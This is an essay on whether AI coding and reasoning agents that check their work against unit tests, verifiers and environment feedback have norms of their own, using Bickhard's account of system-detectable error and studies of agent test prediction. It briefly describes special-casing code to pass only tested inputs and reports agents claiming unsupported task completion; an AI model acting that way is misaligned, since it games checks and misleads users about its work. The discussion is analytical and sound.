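# Whether AI agents that check their work against tests, verifiers and environment feedback have norms of their own

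## Agents that check their work, and whose standard they check it against

An AI agent is an AI model that acts in steps through software tools and sees the result of each step. Calling it an agent does not imply that it has goals. Many agents check their own work: a coding agent writes a program, runs tests on it, reads which ones failed and revises the code until they pass. A person who works this way usually wants the program to be right. Whether anything similar is true of the agent is a question for the philosophy of mind as much as for engineering, and it has two separate parts. The first is whether the agent can detect that its output misses a standard. The second is whether the standard is the agent's own, so that missing it is a failure for the agent and not only for the people who built it or use it. The philosopher Mark Bickhard has argued that a system represents the world only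 if it can detect its own errors, so the question also bears on whether AI agents represent the world.

### Three kinds of system

A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code and reports whether the output matches an expected value. When a user tells a coding agent to fix failing tests, the agent typically runs the tests, reads the error output, finds and reads the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, describes this sequence.

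The model inside such an agent requests commands, and the ordinary software around it (the scaffold, or "harness" in the companies' own usage) runs them. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in OpenAI's equivalent product. The model produces either a message to the user or a request for a command. If it requests a command, the scaffold runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message. A test result therefore reaches the model as text, such as "2 failed, 14 passed in 3.1s", an example from a slide in UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*.

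A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train many such models with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem, a verifier marks the result, typically with 1 or 0, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A verifier is any automatic procedure that marks an output correct or incorrect, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists symbolic mathematics software, proof checkers, unit tests, database lookups and game outcomes. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Their verifier compared final answers with known results and ran code against predefined test cases. The training also rewarded correct formatting, but it did not judge the reasoning itself. The model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination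 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its written reasoning came to include checks of its own steps, which Guo and colleagues had not explicitly taught it. The model still makes these checks when it answers questions after training, without a verifier.

Other agents learn of a mistake when an action fails. The software-repair agent in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) edits a file by specifying the old text and its replacement. If nothing in the file is close enough to the old text, the edit fails and the scaffold returns the most similar line as a hint. A malformed command returns an error message and uses up a step. In *PhoneWorld* (2026), a coding agent builds Android apps and repairs them in response to compiler messages, crashes and buttons that do nothing. All of this is environment feedback, which covers whatever comes back after an action, whether someone wrote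 it, like a compiler's error message, or nobody intended it as a test, like a dead button.

One agent can be of all three kinds at once, since a reasoning model can run in a scaffold that runs tests and returns errors. Designers often prescribe the checking as well as the standard. The prompt in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tells a coding agent to test its code, compare the output with the expected output, and fix the code if they differ. When the scaffold in *Self-Evolving Agents* has a test runner, it blocks submission until the agent has run the tests on its latest edits. The Texas slides describe an agent without such a rule, which wrote a solution, reread it, judged it fine and stopped. With the same model and a redesigned scaffold, the score on a set of 89 tasks rose from 52.8 to 66.5, and the slides give most credit to the rule that the agent must run the verification. An agent that runs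 its tests may simply be following an instruction, so the habit alone is weak evidence of what, if anything, the agent is trying to achieve.

### The days of February

Suppose a user asks an agent for a function that takes a year and returns the number of days in February. The request includes two unit tests, which require 28 for 2023 and 29 for 2024. The agent writes a function that returns 29 whenever the year is divisible by 4. It passes both tests but gives the wrong answer for 2100. Under the Gregorian rule, which the U.S. Naval Observatory's *Leap Years* sets out, a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so February 2100 has 28 days.

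A cruder function that returns 29 for 2024 and 28 for every other year also passes. This is special-casing, which means writing code that gives the expected output only for the tested inputs.

| The function returns 29 if the year is… | 2023 | 2024 | 2028 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a leap year under the full Gregorian rule | 28 | 29 | 29 | 28 |
| divisible by 4 | 28 | 29 | 29 | 29 (wrong) |
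| 2024 | 28 | 29 | 28 (wrong) | 28 |

The special-cased function happens to give the right answer for 2100. Held-out tests, which check the same task but which the agent cannot see while it works, would therefore catch different faults depending on the year tested. The divisible-by-4 rule would fail a test for 2100 and the special-cased function would pass it, while a test for 2028 would give the opposite results.

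Real projects have the same gap. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined the first self-test that passed in each of 893 coding runs with the model Qwen3.6-27B. In 52% of the runs, the agent had run the file or module that holds the benchmark's hidden tests, yet 28% of the patches from those runs failed the hidden tests. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) states the general rule that passing every public test is necessary but not sufficient for a correct solution.

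Passing the tests is necessary for correct code only if the tests are right. If a third, faulty test expected 29 days in February 2100, the divisible-by-4 function would pass all three tests and the correct function would fail one. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) describes real coding tasks whose tests expect output containing typing errors. The team argues that every verifier is a proxy for what people intend, so it can accept wrong work and reject right work. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) audited four verifiers of mathematical answers and found both kinds of error. Each verifier is a program that tidies a piece of text and compares it with a reference. Acceptance rates for correct answers in a different but equivalent form ranged from 53.8% to 95.2% across the four programs. A full stop after a correct expression could be enough for a rejection, while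 one program accepted 10,001 where the answer was 10,000.

### Standard, norm and own norm

A standard is what an output or action is measured against. The two tests and the Gregorian calendar are both standards for the February function. A norm is a standard that something is supposed to meet, so missing it counts as a failure. The function has twelve lines, so it misses a standard of ten, but that is a failure only if somebody wanted it short.

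Excel treats 1900 as a leap year, which it was not. According to Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year*, an earlier spreadsheet program, Lotus 1-2-3, had made the assumption, and Excel adopted it for compatibility. Correcting it now would shift almost every date in existing worksheets by a day. A unit test that checks for 29 days in February 1900 is faulty if the function is supposed to follow the calendar, but correct if the function is supposed to reproduce Excel's dates. The people who want the function determine which of these it is supposed to do, not the code or the test.

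A system's own norm, or intrinsic norm, applies to the system itself and not only to its designers, users or observers. A thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the heating on when the room falls to 17. The setpoint is a standard, and for the householder it is also a norm. If the boiler breaks and the room stays at 17, something has gone wrong for the householder, but it is hard to say what has gone wrong for the thermostat, which would have worked just as well with any other setpoint. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) does not count the thermostat as an agent because it keeps the setpoint but only compares the current temperature with it.

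A pupil who checks sums against the answer key at the back of the book is, like these agents, measuring an output against a standard that somebody else supplied. If the key has a misprint, a pupil who wants only to match the key will copy it, while one who wants the sums to be right will work the sum again and conclude that the key is wrong. For the second pupil, an undetected mistake is a failure whatever the teacher thinks of it.

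The misprint does not give us a reliable test for AI, because an agent could reject the faulty February test without holding correctness as its own norm. An agent that objects to 29 days in February 2100 has compared the test with the calendar rule, which it learned from text that people wrote. It has found that the two standards disagree, but neither has to be its own. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) draws the same distinction, between norms that govern a system and norms that others merely use to evaluate it. It argues that AI built on optimization is an instrument, which others evaluate against norms that do not govern it.

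A norm can also be a system's "own" in more than one sense. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) reports a 2009 account of agency by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, in which the system itself must determine its goals or norms. This restricts where a norm can come from, so it is stricter than requiring only that the norm apply to the system. But people get most of their norms from other people and still count them as their own.

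### Evaluating oneself and supplying the criteria

Rafiee and Sutton (2026) draw nearly the same division in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*. They ask whether an AI system can evaluate its own behaviour, and whether the criteria of success and failure arise from the system or are imposed from outside. Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The paper's standard for judging AI systems comes from enactivism, a school of cognitive science that starts from living things. An organism must keep itself going, so its dealings with the world can go well or badly for it, and enactivists think this is where norms originate.

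| Kind of system | Does it evaluate its own behaviour? | Where do the criteria come from? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning, and large language models | No; correctness comes from comparison with an external signal, such as a human label | Outside: the data and the labels |
| Classical symbolic planning | Barely; it checks preset conditions, pass or fail, with no assessment along the way | Outside: goals fixed in advance |
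| Planning and control systems that use feedback | Yes, continuously and by degrees, but only as distance from the target at each moment | Outside: the target or cost function |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, over whole courses of action, including delayed effects | Outside: the reward function |

Self-evaluation improves from row to row, but the criteria always come from the same source. Rafiee and Sutton see progress in some research, such as systems that generate an internal reward for getting better at predicting their surroundings, but they hold that no AI system has norms that arise from its own organization.

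Agents are hard to place in this grading. Rafiee and Sutton give language models the lowest grade, alongside supervised learning, because in their view these models cannot evaluate their outputs without outsourcing the evaluation. That fairly describes the model inside a coding agent, where a failing test reveals the model's error. But the model, scaffold and tests together check fixed conditions as a planner does, and repeat the check during the work as a controller does, so the grade depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Reasoning models are harder to place. DeepSeek-R1-Zero rechecks its steps with no verifier attached, and denying that it evaluates itself requires an argument that such rechecking does not count. The grading of the criteria applies to agents more easily, since people write the tests, the answer keys and the rewards. The failed edit is the least clear case,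 because no one set a standard that the file must contain the text, though someone did set the task that makes its absence matter.

The answer bears on a wider dispute over whether AI systems have goals of their own or only serve other people's. If an agent's standards belong only to its designers, "the agent is trying to pass the tests" is shorthand for what the designers built, and a bad result traces back to whoever wrote the tests or the reward. But an agent with some standard of its own is pursuing something that may differ from what anyone asked for. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) denies that language models are genuine agents, partly because they have externally defined training objectives in place of intrinsic norms. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) leans towards the opposite view, arguing that simple artefacts get their meaning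 from human purposes, whereas an AI system can follow a course that does not directly depend on its makers, and its internal states may have a meaning that is "not in our service".

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, doubt that such disputes have a single answer. Every system with outputs fits some goal; even a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees can be described as having 20 degrees as its goal. An observer needs a further principle to separate meaningful goals from empty ones, and Abel and colleagues call the choice of principle arbitrary. But they also leave open which principles are defensible, and if some are more defensible than others, there is still reason to debate the choice. One candidate is simplicity, by which *Agents and Devices* (2018) treats a working thermostat as a borderline case, because "a switch" and "a thing that keeps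 the room near 20" are about equally simple descriptions. For a Go-playing network, "it wants to win" is far simpler than a list of its weights. Another candidate is Bickhard's condition, which depends on what the system itself can detect, regardless of which description an observer finds convenient.

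## What it means for a system to detect its own error

Bickhard (2009), in *The interactivist model*, requires any theory of representation to explain how an agent could detect, "however fallibly and occasionally", errors in its own representations. The agent may miss most of its errors and raise false alarms, but it must be able to catch some itself, without relying on an observer who can see both the agent and its surroundings. Errors it can catch this way are system-detectable. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" has no such ability. The driver learns that the reading is wrong when the engine dies, but nothing in the gauge could register the error.

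Bickhard's *Interaction and Representation* (1999) gives the reason for this condition. A representation must be capable of being true or false, and it is a representation only for someone or something for which it can be true or false. The gauge's reading can be false for the driver but not for the gauge itself, so it represents the fuel level for the driver and nothing for the gauge.

### The sceptic's argument

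An old sceptical argument concludes that nobody can detect their own errors. To find out whether a representation is true, I would have to compare it with the thing it represents. But I have access to that thing only through my representations of it, so I can only compare representations with one another.

Bickhard thinks philosophers are wrong to set this argument aside as unsolvable, as they often do, because a creature that cannot detect its errors cannot correct its actions or learn from its mistakes. People and animals plainly do both. The sceptic's argument must therefore have a false premise, and any theory of representation on which the argument succeeds must also be false.

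Bickhard uses this reasoning mainly against theories on which a state represents whatever it reliably corresponds to. Suppose a state in an animal's brain responds to cows, and a horse on a dark night sets it off. If the state represents whatever sets it off, it now correctly represents "cow or horse on a dark night". If the right correspondence is missing, the state represents nothing, so in neither case does it falsely represent a cow. The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed counting the horse cases as errors on the grounds that horses trigger the state only because cows do, while cows would trigger it even if horses never did. Bickhard replies that even if this works, only someone with independent access to the cows, the horses and the brain state could apply it, and the animal has no such access. Theories that fix what a state represents by its history have the same problem, since a frog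 has no access to its evolutionary history.

The claim that learning requires error detection is easier to challenge. A neural network trained on labelled pictures gets better at telling cows from horses without detecting its own mistakes. A separate training program computes the difference between the network's output and the label, then adjusts the network. Bickhard answers that any learning without error detection is "pre-formed or pre-designed". That seems doubtful for a network that ends up classifying pictures nobody labelled, although one could also count the training program as part of the learner. Either way, the argument against the sceptic still holds, because it needs only some cases in which a creature corrects itself, such as a person who pushes a door, feels that it won't open and pulls instead.

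### Anticipating one's own states

Bickhard denies that a representation must always be compared with something outside the system. In his view, the most basic representation is an anticipation, an internal state that indicates how an interaction will turn out and that the interaction can prove wrong. The system anticipates a later state of its own. A person trying to open a door, for example, anticipates feeling it give way and can compare that with the feeling that follows, because both are available from the inside.

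The anticipation is still about the world, because the door helps to determine which feeling follows. Someone who anticipates that a push will succeed is in effect treating the door as one that opens when pushed. This presupposes that the door is unlocked, hinged the right way and free of furniture on the far side, though the person need not spell any of this out. A failed push shows that at least one of these presuppositions was false, but not which one.

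Representations of this kind have much less content than we usually ascribe to a mind. According to Bickhard, a frog that flicks its tongue at a fly represents an opportunity to flick its tongue and eat, not a fly. Richer content has to come from many linked anticipations. A child with a toy block can look at it, turn it over, chew it or throw it, and each of these leaves the others available, perhaps after a further step such as turning the block back. These possibilities survive if the child puts the block in a box and leaves the room, but not if someone burns the block. For Bickhard, to represent the block is to have this stable web of anticipations. A child who mistakes something else for a block has the same anticipations, and a closer look may show that some of them are wrong.

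The sceptic could object that all this gives the system information only about itself. A broken sensor would make a successful push look like a failure, and something other than a door could happen to produce the expected feeling. Bickhard's condition allows for both cases, since it requires only fallible detection. A met anticipation therefore does not prove that the world is as the system takes it to be. But the sceptic claimed that nobody can detect an error at all, and that claim is false if mismatches sometimes occur because the world is not as anticipated.

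### A minimal robot

The proposal uses anticipation to explain representation, so it would be circular if a system had to represent an outcome in order to anticipate it. In *Robots and Representations* (1998), Bickhard tries to avoid this circle with a robot design that uses only ordinary programming parts. The main one is the pointer, a stored address that directs a program to a place in its memory or to one of its subroutines. For a robot in front of a door, the design works as follows.

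1. A pointer to the robot's pushing subroutine marks pushing as something the robot can do here.
2. Another pointer, linked to the first, picks out a memory location that will contain a 1 if the push ends as expected, with the arm extended.
3. The robot runs the subroutine. The motors press on the door, the door gives way or resists, and the sensors change the robot's internal state accordingly.
4. When the subroutine ends, the location either contains a 1 or does not. If it does not, the indication was false. That fact is now present in the robot and can affect what it does next, such as trying to pull.

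None of these steps requires the robot to represent a door or even the expected state. It only has to point to a location in its own memory. The outcome has to be internal because anticipating "the door is open" would already require a representation of the door. The pointers also let the robot compare the indicated outcomes of several possible actions before choosing one.

Bickhard found the third step missing from the symbol-processing programs and neural networks of the time. They processed inputs, but their outputs did not affect an environment and return as new inputs. When a network labels a horse "cow" and stops there, nothing happens that could conflict with the label, so the error exists only for the user.

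The design does not explain why one ending of the push should count as a failure. The robot could just be sorting doors into those that open and those that do not, and then neither ending would be a mistake. Bickhard argues in *Representational Content in Humans and Machines* (1993) that a subsystem that can end in state A or state B only tells two kinds of environment apart, and represents neither. On his account, representation begins when the subsystem is part of a goal-directed system that tries one strategy for reaching its goal if the subsystem ends in A and another if it ends in B. If the chosen strategy reaches none of its expected end states, the system has been wrong about its environment.

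A strategy can also reach its expected end state without meeting the goal, which Bickhard calls instrumental error. For example, the robot's arm extends and the door opens, but the door leads to a cupboard and the goal was to get to the kitchen. A robot that checked only the 1 in memory would miss this error. Once the difference between failing and sorting depends on a goal, it matters whether the goal is the robot's or the engineer's.

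### Five conditions

Bickhard derives five requirements for a theory of representation. The theory must allow a system to detect its own errors, access the content of its representations, and compare that content with what they represent. The content must also be internally related to the representation, meaning that the representation could not be what it is without that content, just as an arc could not be the arc it is without its relation to the centre of its circle. Three dots in Morse code fail this requirement because they stand for "S" only by convention. Finally, representation must be able to arise from things that are not representations, since the universe once contained none.

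These are requirements on theories, so to apply them to a particular machine it helps to restate them as conditions on the machine. The requirements of access and comparison become four conditions on how the machine works. The requirements about the origin of content become one condition about whose error a mismatch is, because a designer can give a machine its content much as a convention gives Morse code its content. The table applies these five conditions to the robot, an ordinary thermostat, and a thermostat that sounds an alarm if the room has not warmed up an hour after it switches the heating on.

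| Condition | Robot at the door | Ordinary thermostat | Thermostat with alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system anticipates an outcome | Yes: a 1 after the push | No | Yes: a warmer room within the hour |
| It has access to the actual outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It compares the two itself | Yes | No: it compares the temperature with the setpoint | Yes |
| It acts differently on a mismatch | Yes: it tries pulling | No: it responds to cold, not to a failed anticipation | Yes: it sounds the alarm |
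| The mismatch is an error for the system, and not only under a designer's reading | Disputed | Does not arise | Disputed |

The fourth condition is slightly stricter than Bickhard's. In his papers from the 1990s, a mismatch only has to be available to influence what the system does next, so a system could detect an error and carry on as before. But what a system does after a mismatch is usually the best evidence that it detected it.

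The four functional conditions are easy to meet, since the alarm needs little more than a timer and a comparison. If a system meets them and still seems to have no errors of its own, the fifth condition must explain why.

### Whether the robot's errors are its own

Bickhard's papers differ on the fifth condition. *Robots and Representations* holds that moderately complex robots have representations for themselves, and not just for a designer, user or observer, because the robot itself detects the failed indication. On this reading, a system that meets the four functional conditions thereby meets the fifth, if it is complex enough.

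The 2009 paper ties truth and falsity to systems that maintain themselves, such as a bacterium that swims towards sugar and would die without it. An activity is "true to its nature" when it helps to keep the system going, and an anticipation can be false for the organism because such an activity can fail. Our robot's continued existence does not depend on whether it gets through the door. *Normativity* (Allen and Bickhard, 2011) likewise grounds representation in systems that need constant exchange with their surroundings to keep existing.

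Bickhard's papers do not show a change of position after he presented the robot paper at a conference in Zurich in August 1998, since the same two ideas appear before and after it. The 1993 paper explains functions by self-maintenance, with a flame as its simple example, and offers a framework for building machines with genuine representation. The 1999 paper also bases its account of function on flames and other open systems, and describes representation as having emerged "in living beings, and in machines".

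A condition in the 1999 paper connects them. The pointer design explains representation without appeal to an observer only if the pointers' functions are also independent of any observer. The robot paper takes those functions for granted. Bickhard's *Function, Anticipation, Representation* (about 2000) rules out the easiest way of supplying them. It argues that a function that comes from a designer or user, as a word processor's does, "will not suffice" to make representation normative. The robot's pushing subroutine is for opening doors because an engineer wrote it for that purpose, so by this standard its failures belong to the engineer rather than the robot.

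Bickhard came closest to reconciling the two positions in an interview. *Dr. Mark Bickhard* (Faggella, 2015) reports his view that computers are not normative, and that robots as we now conceive them do not depend on their own activity as living things do. But he adds that future robots might have a stake in the world, and that there would then be a difference between successfully and unsuccessfully indicating what they could do. If that difference still lies in the future, the robots of 1998 did not have it, and the claim in the robot paper was too strong. Another account of Bickhard's views, by Emerj, grants that some robots can simulate many of the relevant interactions. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) takes up the stricter position that purely computational processes wholly lack values that belong to the system itself.

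Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "for the system", which has two senses. An error can be for a system because the system can detect and use it, or because something has gone wrong from the system's own point of view. The robot's failed push is an error for the robot in the first sense. The 1998 paper infers representation for the robot from this, while the later texts also require the second sense.

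The sceptic's argument supports only the requirement that a system be able to detect a mismatch. A robot can use a mismatch to correct its actions and to learn, whether or not anything is at stake for it, so explaining error-guided action doesn't require self-maintenance. That requirement needs a separate argument about where norms come from. Bickhard's would be that without a norm the robot has no error to detect, only a difference between two states that somebody else calls an error. This is a serious point, since the same mechanism could just as well be sorting doors, but it concerns whose standard it is, not whether the system can detect a mismatch.

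### Error as incoherence

The philosophers Krystyna Bielecka and Marcin Miłkowski agree with Bickhard that a system must be able to detect its errors, but they explain detection differently. *I Err, Therefore I Think* (2019), Bielecka's summary of a book on misrepresentation, proposes that a system recognizes error when some of its representations are incoherent with each other. In *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms*, a 2020 chapter, Bielecka and Miłkowski describe mechanisms that contain, or interact with, another mechanism that checks coherence. They argue that when a system has such a check, the truth or falsity of a representation causally affects what the system does.

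An example from Bielecka and Miłkowski's *Representationalism and Rationality* shows how error detection can require less than it does on Bickhard's account. Alice is waiting at a bus stop with no timetable. She remembers that the bus comes at 9:05, but the company cancelled the service the day before. If error detection depends on a failed anticipation, Alice can find out only when the bus does not come. But suppose a neighbour mentions the cancellation at nine o'clock. Alice can then notice that this contradicts what she remembers, before any action of hers has failed. An agent that rejects the faulty test for February 2100 because it conflicts with the Gregorian rule would likewise have detected an error without running any code.

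In other respects Bielecka and Miłkowski ask for more than Bickhard does. They point out that a control system can use simple negative feedback to revise its model of what it controls without being sensitive to the model's content. It becomes sensitive to accuracy when it checks whether the model is consistent with several sources of feedback. The robot with a single 1 in memory would probably not meet this standard. They also think a bacterium can follow a chemical trail without representations, whereas Bickhard treats the sugar-seeking bacterium as an early step towards them.

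If two representations contradict each other, at least one is false, and even a sceptic can accept that inference. But the contradiction does not show the system which one to give up, and a perfectly coherent set of beliefs can still be mostly false. Without the neighbour, everything in Alice's mind at nine o'clock fits together. A false memory may likewise agree with everything else a person believes, and *The coherence conception of representational error* (2020) examines Bielecka's account critically in the light of research on how such memories form. *Koherencja drogowskazem prawdy?* ("Is coherence a guide to truth?", 2020) considers cases in which the pursuit of coherence seems to produce false representations. It concludes that these counterexamples are only apparent, and that coherence remains a sound basis for a system's "epistemic hygiene". Even if that is right, and coherence is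 a good policy for revising beliefs, many errors could still go unnoticed.

Bickhard could also object that checking representations against one another is circular in the way the sceptic described. Using several sources of feedback partly avoids the circle, because some of the feedback comes from the world. When the bus fails to appear, Alice's memory conflicts with what she sees, and the two accounts describe nearly the same event. They still differ because a check for coherence needs representations that already have content, so it cannot explain how they got it.

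Bielecka and Miłkowski turn to teleosemantics for that explanation. This is the view that a representation's content depends on the biological function of the mechanism that produces or uses it. Piekarski (2020), in *Normative Representational Mechanisms and Coherence-Based Account of System-Detectable Error*, argues that this approach struggles with the problems of attribution and of the observer. Piekarski defends the coherence account but thinks it also needs an account of norms as part of the world, not only as part of our explanations.

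The gap is wider for AI agents because they have no biological functions. A program that flags two different birth dates for one person in a customer database has found an incoherence, and may even correct it. But the entries conflict only because people use them to record birth dates, and a person has only one.

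## Coding agents that run unit tests

A coding agent acts, gets a result it did not choose, and adjusts its next action to that result. This seems to meet Bickhard's four functional conditions, but one of them, that the system anticipates an outcome, is easy to assume without checking. The February function is simple enough to show where the agent would have to anticipate an outcome.

### One run of the February example

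Suppose the agent makes a common mistake in its first draft. It reverses the check for whether the year is divisible by 4, so the function returns 29 for 2023 and 28 for 2024. The table shows what each step of the run adds to the model's context, which is the text the scaffold sends to the model on each call.

| Step | What happens | What the step adds to the context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user sends the request | The request and the two tests, after the scaffold's standing instructions |
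| 2 | The model writes the function and the scaffold saves it | The faulty code and a confirmation |
| 3 | The model writes that both tests should pass now and requests a test run | The prediction and the command |
| 4 | The test runner calls the function with each year and compares the answer with the expected number | Nothing, because the model is idle |
| 5 | The scaffold passes on the runner's report | "2023: expected 28, got 29", a similar line for 2024, and "2 failed" |
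| 6 | The model writes that the condition is reversed and corrects it | The explanation and the divisible-by-4 function |
| 7 | The runner tests the new version and the model reports success to the user | "2 passed" and the final message |

At step 3 the agent anticipates that the report will show two passes. The 28 in the test is a standard that the user supplied, not the agent's anticipation. At step 4 the runner compares the output, 29, with this standard. The agent has access to the actual outcome from step 5, when the report enters the context. If anything compares the expected passes with the reported failures, it is the model at step 6, and only this comparison is of the kind Bickhard requires. The agent also acts differently on a mismatch, since after "2 passed" it would have reported to the user instead of editing the code.

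Many agents run the tests without stating a prediction of the results. An agent that has no expectation, reads "failed" and edits the code is like the ordinary thermostat, which responds to cold and not to a failed anticipation. An agent with an expectation would do the same thing in this run, so watching an agent correct the code does not show which kind it is.

A programmer who writes a new test for a known bug usually runs it before fixing anything. The test should fail, and a pass means that it misses the bug. An agent that expected the failure would treat a pass as a sign that something is wrong, whereas one that only reacts to the word "failed" would carry on. Some scaffolds make this check themselves. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent writes a test, another repairs the code, and the scaffold sends back any test that passes on the unrepaired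 code. Programmers wrote the expectation of failure into that scaffold, and the model may not share it.

A written prediction does not establish whether a coding agent expected its tests to pass. "Both tests should pass now" could be a stock phrase with no effect on what the model does next, and a model could expect a pass without writing so. Language models assign probabilities to the next piece of text, so a model processing the test report assigns some probability to "passed" just before it reaches "failed". During training, a program would use the difference between the model's prediction and the actual text to adjust the model. That program does not run in ordinary use, so the difference counts as a detected mismatch only if the model's later processing uses it.

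### Whether models can predict test results

An agent can usefully anticipate a test result only if its model can tell code that will pass from code that will fail. In *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs*, Bogomolov and Zharov (2026) showed twelve models tests and the library code they exercise, and asked them to predict the results without running the code. The 435 examples came from real bug reports in Python projects, with the code taken from before or after the fix. GPT-5.5 identified 73.5% of the failures, and 98.7% of the failures it predicted were real. Each of the other eleven models missed more than half of the failures, and the weakest, Qwen3-30B, missed 97.5%. Most were strongly biased towards predicting a pass.

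A failure does prove such an expectation wrong, but an expectation that hardly varies with the code carries little information about the code. Bogomolov and Zharov report that Claude Sonnet 4.6, which supervised their experiments, kept predicting that a run would take about 20 minutes, whether it took seven minutes or two hours. It did not adjust its prediction even after repeated errors.

The ability may be improving quickly, since GPT-5.4 had caught only 23.5% of the failures. It also seems to correlate with successful repair. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) asked three models to predict which lines of a program the failing tests would execute, before and after the model's own patch. Predictions were more accurate, on average, when the patch passed. The link may not be causal, since a simple program is presumably easier both to predict and to repair.

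Predictions about whole tasks are worse. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 difficult repairs. They then asked a second agent built on the same model how likely each patch was to be correct. The second agent could read the code but not run it.

| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
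| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Asking the second agent to look for bugs, rather than whether the patch was right, reduced the overestimate by up to 15 points. Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates during the runs. Confidence usually fell as a run went on, but it fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones, so the drop was almost no help in predicting whether a run would succeed.

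In all three studies, the researchers asked the models to predict test outcomes. The results show that models can do this to some degree, but not whether a coding agent does it without being asked.

### Three errors behind one failed test

If the agent predicts that a test will pass and it fails, the prediction was false. The code may also be wrong, and the user may be about to get something other than what they want. These are separate errors, and the February function can have any of them without the others.

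| Function and tests | Test report | "All the tests will pass" | The code, by the calendar | What the user wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed first draft, two correct tests | 2 failed | False | Wrong | Not met |
| Divisible-by-4 rule, two correct tests | 2 passed | True | Wrong for 2100 | Not met if the user's dates reach 2100 |
| Full Gregorian rule, with the faulty extra test for 2100 | 1 failed | False | Right | Met |
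| Full Gregorian rule, for a user who needs Excel's dates | 2 passed | True | Right | Not met for 1900 |

Only the prediction matches the report in every row, because the prediction is about the report. The report doesn't settle whether the code is right, because the tests leave out some years and may themselves be wrong. When the correct function fails the faulty test, the agent learns that one of its assumptions was false, but not whether the fault is in the code or the test. If it assumes that the fault is in the code, it will break a function that worked. Bickhard's robot also can't tell which of its assumptions was false when the door does not open.

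*Accepted but Wrong* (2026) examined 52 tasks in which models had to update programs after a software library changed its behaviour. Tests on typical inputs let through 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding a single unusual input from the library's release notes cut this to 6.5%. Similarly, testing the year 2100 would expose a leap-year program that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4.

Faulty tests also occur in practice. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) describes a task from a widely used benchmark that asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. The task's example gives 4 for an input of 5, but the factorial of 4 is 24, which is not divisible by 5. A correct solution would therefore fail the example. In *Rebuild Dossier* (2026), an automatically generated test typed into a web page before it was ready, and the input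 was lost. No real user would have typed that fast, but the agent rebuilding the app treated the test's behaviour as a requirement.

*The Verification Horizon* is mainly about the gap between the code and what the user wants. The Qwen Team wants a verifier that is practical to use at scale, reflects what people intend, and cannot be exploited by a capable model. Unit tests are practical at scale and fairly hard to exploit, but they "cover only a thin layer of intent". The team thinks even careful users often cannot state their full expectations until a counterexample shows them what they left out. Somebody who asks for the number of days in February may not think about 2100, which is not a leap year, until a wrong date appears in a schedule.

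The team built an AI judge to check training tasks for these faults and compared its judgments with human assessments. On a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, the judge scored 91 to 95 out of 100 on whether an instruction was clear, but only 75 to 81 on whether the tests matched the instruction. The team also found that flawed tasks were much more common among those a model never solved than among those it usually solved. A test that keeps failing is therefore some evidence against the test as well as the code, though an agent working on one task cannot see the pattern across tasks.

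Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap in *AgentSWE*, where coding agents had to build other agents to meet a written requirement. The builders could try their work on a few example cases, and hidden cases then tested it against the full requirement. No builder came close to meeting the requirement, and some claimed without support that the work was complete.

### How much test results improve the code

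If a test report shows only whether an agent's prediction was right, it should help the agent write better code to the extent that the tests match the real task. The evidence fits this fairly well.

In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had three agents make 3,000 repair attempts in total on 200 bugs, varying how freely the agents could run code. In the strictest setting, the prompt told the agents not to run tests, and the software the tests needed was missing. The figures below are the percentages of bugs fixed in each of two sets of 100.

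| Agent | Set A, running banned | Set A, running free | Set B, running banned | Set B, running free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 63 | 64 | 64 | 67 |
| Codex (GPT-5.2) | 74 | 73 | 73 | 75 |
| OpenCode (Qwen2.5-Coder-32B) | 7 | 6 | 13 | 14 |

The two commercial agents gained an average of 1.25 percentage points from running code, which was not statistically significant. Across all 600 pairings of an agent and a bug, letting the agents run code freely turned 29 failures into successes and 24 successes into failures. The agents did respond to the results, though, with Claude Code changing its code after a test run in 67.5% of cases and Codex in 31%.

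Part of the explanation is that these agents could fix many of the bugs just by reading the code. The rest is probably that the agents chose or wrote their own tests. Lin and colleagues looked at the bugs that an agent failed to fix with or without running code. Where the agent had tested its patch, its tests had passed at least once in 81% of cases for Claude Code and in all cases for Codex, even though the patch then failed the official tests.

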